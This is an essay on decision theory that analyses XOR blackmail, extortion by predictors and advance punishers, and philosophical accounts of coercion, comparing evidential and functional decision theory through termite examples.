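The robber test uses the right-hand column, where only the XOR letter is harmless. A homeowner who refuses to pay has the termites she would have had anyway. If we compare policies instead, XOR blackmail looks like selective threat, because in both cases the predictor's existence makes no difference to someone who refuses.

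The predictor's letter changes only what the homeowner knows, but it looks like a threat if her expected loss after receiving it is compared with her expected loss before. Before the letter, she expects to lose $100,000 on average. If she gets a letter and would refuse to pay, she expects to lose $1,000,000, which is $900,000 more. By the same standard, a doctor who diagnoses a serious illness would count as causing all the harm the illness does.

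A moral baseline gives the same answer for the XOR letter, since she has no right to a house that nature leaves free of termites. It matters more for mechanical blackmail, where the blackmailer threatens to publish information that incriminates his victim, because exposing a crime may not leave her worse off than she is entitled to be. Kiener describes the usual remedy, which is to count a proposal as illegitimate if it unduly connects a legitimate act, such as reporting a crime, to an unrelated demand. This remedy isn't needed to count the market-crashing virus as a threat.

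A predictor could also have power over something other than the harm. The philosopher David Zimmerman discusses an employer who offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island and stops her from building a boat to leave. Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive because we should judge it against how she would fare without this interference. Suppose the XOR predictor kept termite inspectors away from the homeowner's house. This would cost an EDT agent the $900 that an inspection saves her on average. The predictor would still have no power over the termites, but he would control her evidence, and someone who shares Zimmerman's view would have some reason to call that coercive. In the original story, nobody can check the house, but the predictor isn't the cause.

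### What the predictor gains

The XOR predictor earns an average of (1 − *p*)*c* from each payer, where *p* is the chance of termites and *c* is the amount demanded, and nothing from refusers. A refused letter need cost him only the postage, and it might even bring him useful publicity.

The blackmailer has to inspect houses for termites. Suppose each inspection costs him $200 and each house has a 10% chance of termites. The XOR rule requires him to inspect refusers' houses too, so he profits only if more than about 22% of homeowners would pay. Under the wiki's looser wording, he can forecast first and inspect only the payers' houses. He then profits even if only one homeowner would pay, provided that forecasting costs him nothing.

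If everybody refused to pay, the sender would give up, but there would be just as many termites. Refusing saves a homeowner $1,000 even if the sender never notices and keeps writing, so it is worthwhile whether or not it influences him. In the example where early treatment saves $50,000, refusers would lose an average of $5,000 each if he gave up, so they should hope that other people keep paying.

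When a threat is selective, the blackmailer loses by threatening someone who refuses, so removing the incentive to threaten also removes the harm. Schelling considers threateners who allow for some chance that the other side will make a mistake or act irrationally. He notes that when this chance is the same for two players, the one who would lose more by carrying out a threat may decide not to make it. Similarly, refusers should expect fewer threats from a blackmailer who would lose a lot by carrying them out.

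Advance punishment is more complicated, because the predictor harms people who would never have paid him. Infesting a refuser's house costs him something and earns him nothing from her, so his motive is unclear. He may be following a rule, or he may hope that the punishments will make the scheme profitable overall.

### A punisher who never gives up

Suppose there are 1,000 homeowners and an infallible punisher who spends $200 on each house he infests. No house gets termites naturally. This punisher is fixed, meaning he follows his rule whatever it costs him.

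If all 1,000 homeowners refuse, he spends $200,000 and collects nothing, and they lose a billion dollars in total. Any one of them could have saved her house for $1,000 by being a payer, whatever her neighbours did. Refusing removes his financial incentive, but this protects nobody because he doesn't act on that incentive.

The sender is an extortionist and profits only from people who give in, but neither fact is a reason to refuse. A homeowner who can't stop him does better being someone who pays.

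### A punisher who responds to incentives

Now suppose he works out beforehand whether the scheme would make money, and drops it if it wouldn't. Each homeowner who pays brings in $1,000 and each one who refuses costs him $200, so with 1,000 homeowners he needs at least 167 to pay.

If 600 of the 1,000 homeowners would pay, the extortionist expects a profit of $520,000. If one of those 600 decides to refuse, his expected profit falls by only $1,200, so he continues the scheme and she loses her house. He would drop the scheme only if at least 434 of the 600 refused. Every homeowner would then be better off, including the 400 who were already refusing, but anyone who refuses when too few others do loses her house.

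Schelling describes a similar predicament, in which a man with six bullets in his gun holds up twenty others. They can overpower him if they accept that six of them may die, but they need a way to decide who takes the risk. If he announces that he will shoot whoever moves first, they must also find a way to move together.

When an FDT agent supposes that her procedure outputs "refuse", she supposes it for everyone who runs the same procedure. If at least 434 of the 600 payers run it, refusing ends the scheme, so she refuses. If only 433 do, and the rest would pay regardless, the scheme still makes a profit and she should pay. She therefore needs to know how many of her neighbours decide as she does, a number missing from the usual stories about predictors.

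An EDT agent who has received a demand knows that the scheme is running and that the punisher has foreseen her choice, so she pays. Here she can infer from the demand that at least 167 people would pay, whereas under a fixed punisher she could infer nothing from it because everyone got one.

A punisher could also respond to incentives one house at a time, counting only what he can collect from that owner. He would never infest a refuser's house, because he would spend $200 and gain nothing. An owner who knew this could refuse safely. If she only thinks it likely, refusing carries an average loss of $1,000,000 times the chance that he is a fixed punisher, while paying costs her $1,000 for certain. She should therefore refuse only if she is more than 99.9% sure that he would leave her house alone. With the stock-market sums, a $100 million demand against a $150 million loss, being more than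 one-third sure would be enough.

The house-by-house punisher wants people to think he is fixed, and the best way to convince them is to become fixed. Schelling's work on commitment covers this kind of contest, in which whoever binds himself first has the advantage. The punisher gains nothing by binding himself if the homeowner has already visibly bound herself to refuse, but if he binds himself first, she should pay.

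The punisher's forecasts can also protect an owner. Suppose he decides house by house whether to commit himself to punishing refusal, and does so only when he foresees that the owner would then pay. He has no reason to commit himself against an owner who would still refuse, so her house is safe from him. This makes him, in effect, a selective blackmailer. She still has no protection from a punisher who is committed for some other reason, such as spite.

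### Exploitation without power

Someone could accept that the XOR letter isn't a threat and still think the distinction is unimportant, because the important feature of extortion by predictors is that they make money from people whose way of deciding can be exploited. Yudkowsky's predictor does this systematically. He can send letters to every EDT agent who can afford $1,000, as long as he first checks that each one has no termites. These agents pay just as they would pay an extortionist with a virus, and they would be richer if the predictor could foresee that they would refuse.

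Philosophers' accounts of coercion give this some support. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls an account "coercee-focused" if it explains coercion by how the victim's situation changes when she receives a demand. Most recent accounts, including Nozick's, are of this type. For an EDT agent, the letter lowers the value of refusing as much as a real threat would. If we measured the agent's situation by her own decision theory, and dropped the condition that somebody has to bring the harm about, the letter would count as a threat.

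But far too many other things would also count as threats. The honest predictor in Casper's version of the smoking lesion makes smoking look terrible to an EDT agent, yet he isn't threatening her and doesn't want anything from her.

Joel Feinberg's account seems more promising for the exploitation view, because it allows coercion by someone who doesn't control the victim's situation. In Kiener's example, a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother will have sex with him. Feinberg counts this as a coercive offer, although the millionaire didn't cause the illness. But the millionaire's money would save the child, while nothing the homeowner can buy from the XOR predictor would save her house. Frankfurt's account has the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, one of his conditions is that the victim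 depends on the coercer to meet her needs, and the homeowner doesn't depend on the predictor for a sound house.

Someone who makes a threat or an offer says what they will do if the other person acts in a certain way. The XOR predictor will do nothing in return for the money, so his letter is neither. He also isn't committing fraud, at least in the ordinary sense, since everything he writes is true. He may be most like someone who sells good news to people who would have received it for free.

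Power over the harm seems to be the right test for deciding who has wronged whom. Someone who refuses to pay and has termites can't blame the XOR predictor for them, whereas an advance punisher owes each of his victims a million dollars. But the test doesn't determine whether to pay. A fixed advance punisher and a selective blackmailer both have power over the harm, yet the better policy is to pay the punisher and to refuse the blackmailer if he is accurate enough.

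The fixed punisher also raises a problem for exploitability. He profits from homeowners who pay him, so in one sense he exploits them, but they wouldn't do better by refusing. If exploitation means that a different policy would have left the victim richer, then a homeowner who gives money to this man who infests houses isn't his victim, which is an odd conclusion.

A predictor who sometimes sabotages refusers' sound houses can make a real threat that a homeowner should still refuse. If houses have a 10% natural chance of termites and he sabotages 0.05% of refusers' sound houses, he leaves refusers $450 worse off on average than if he didn't exist. This becomes a threat once he tells people about the sabotage. But paying him costs $900 on average, so a homeowner choosing a policy should refuse. She should refuse the harmless XOR predictor for the same reason, that refusing is cheaper, whether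 or not it discourages the predictor.
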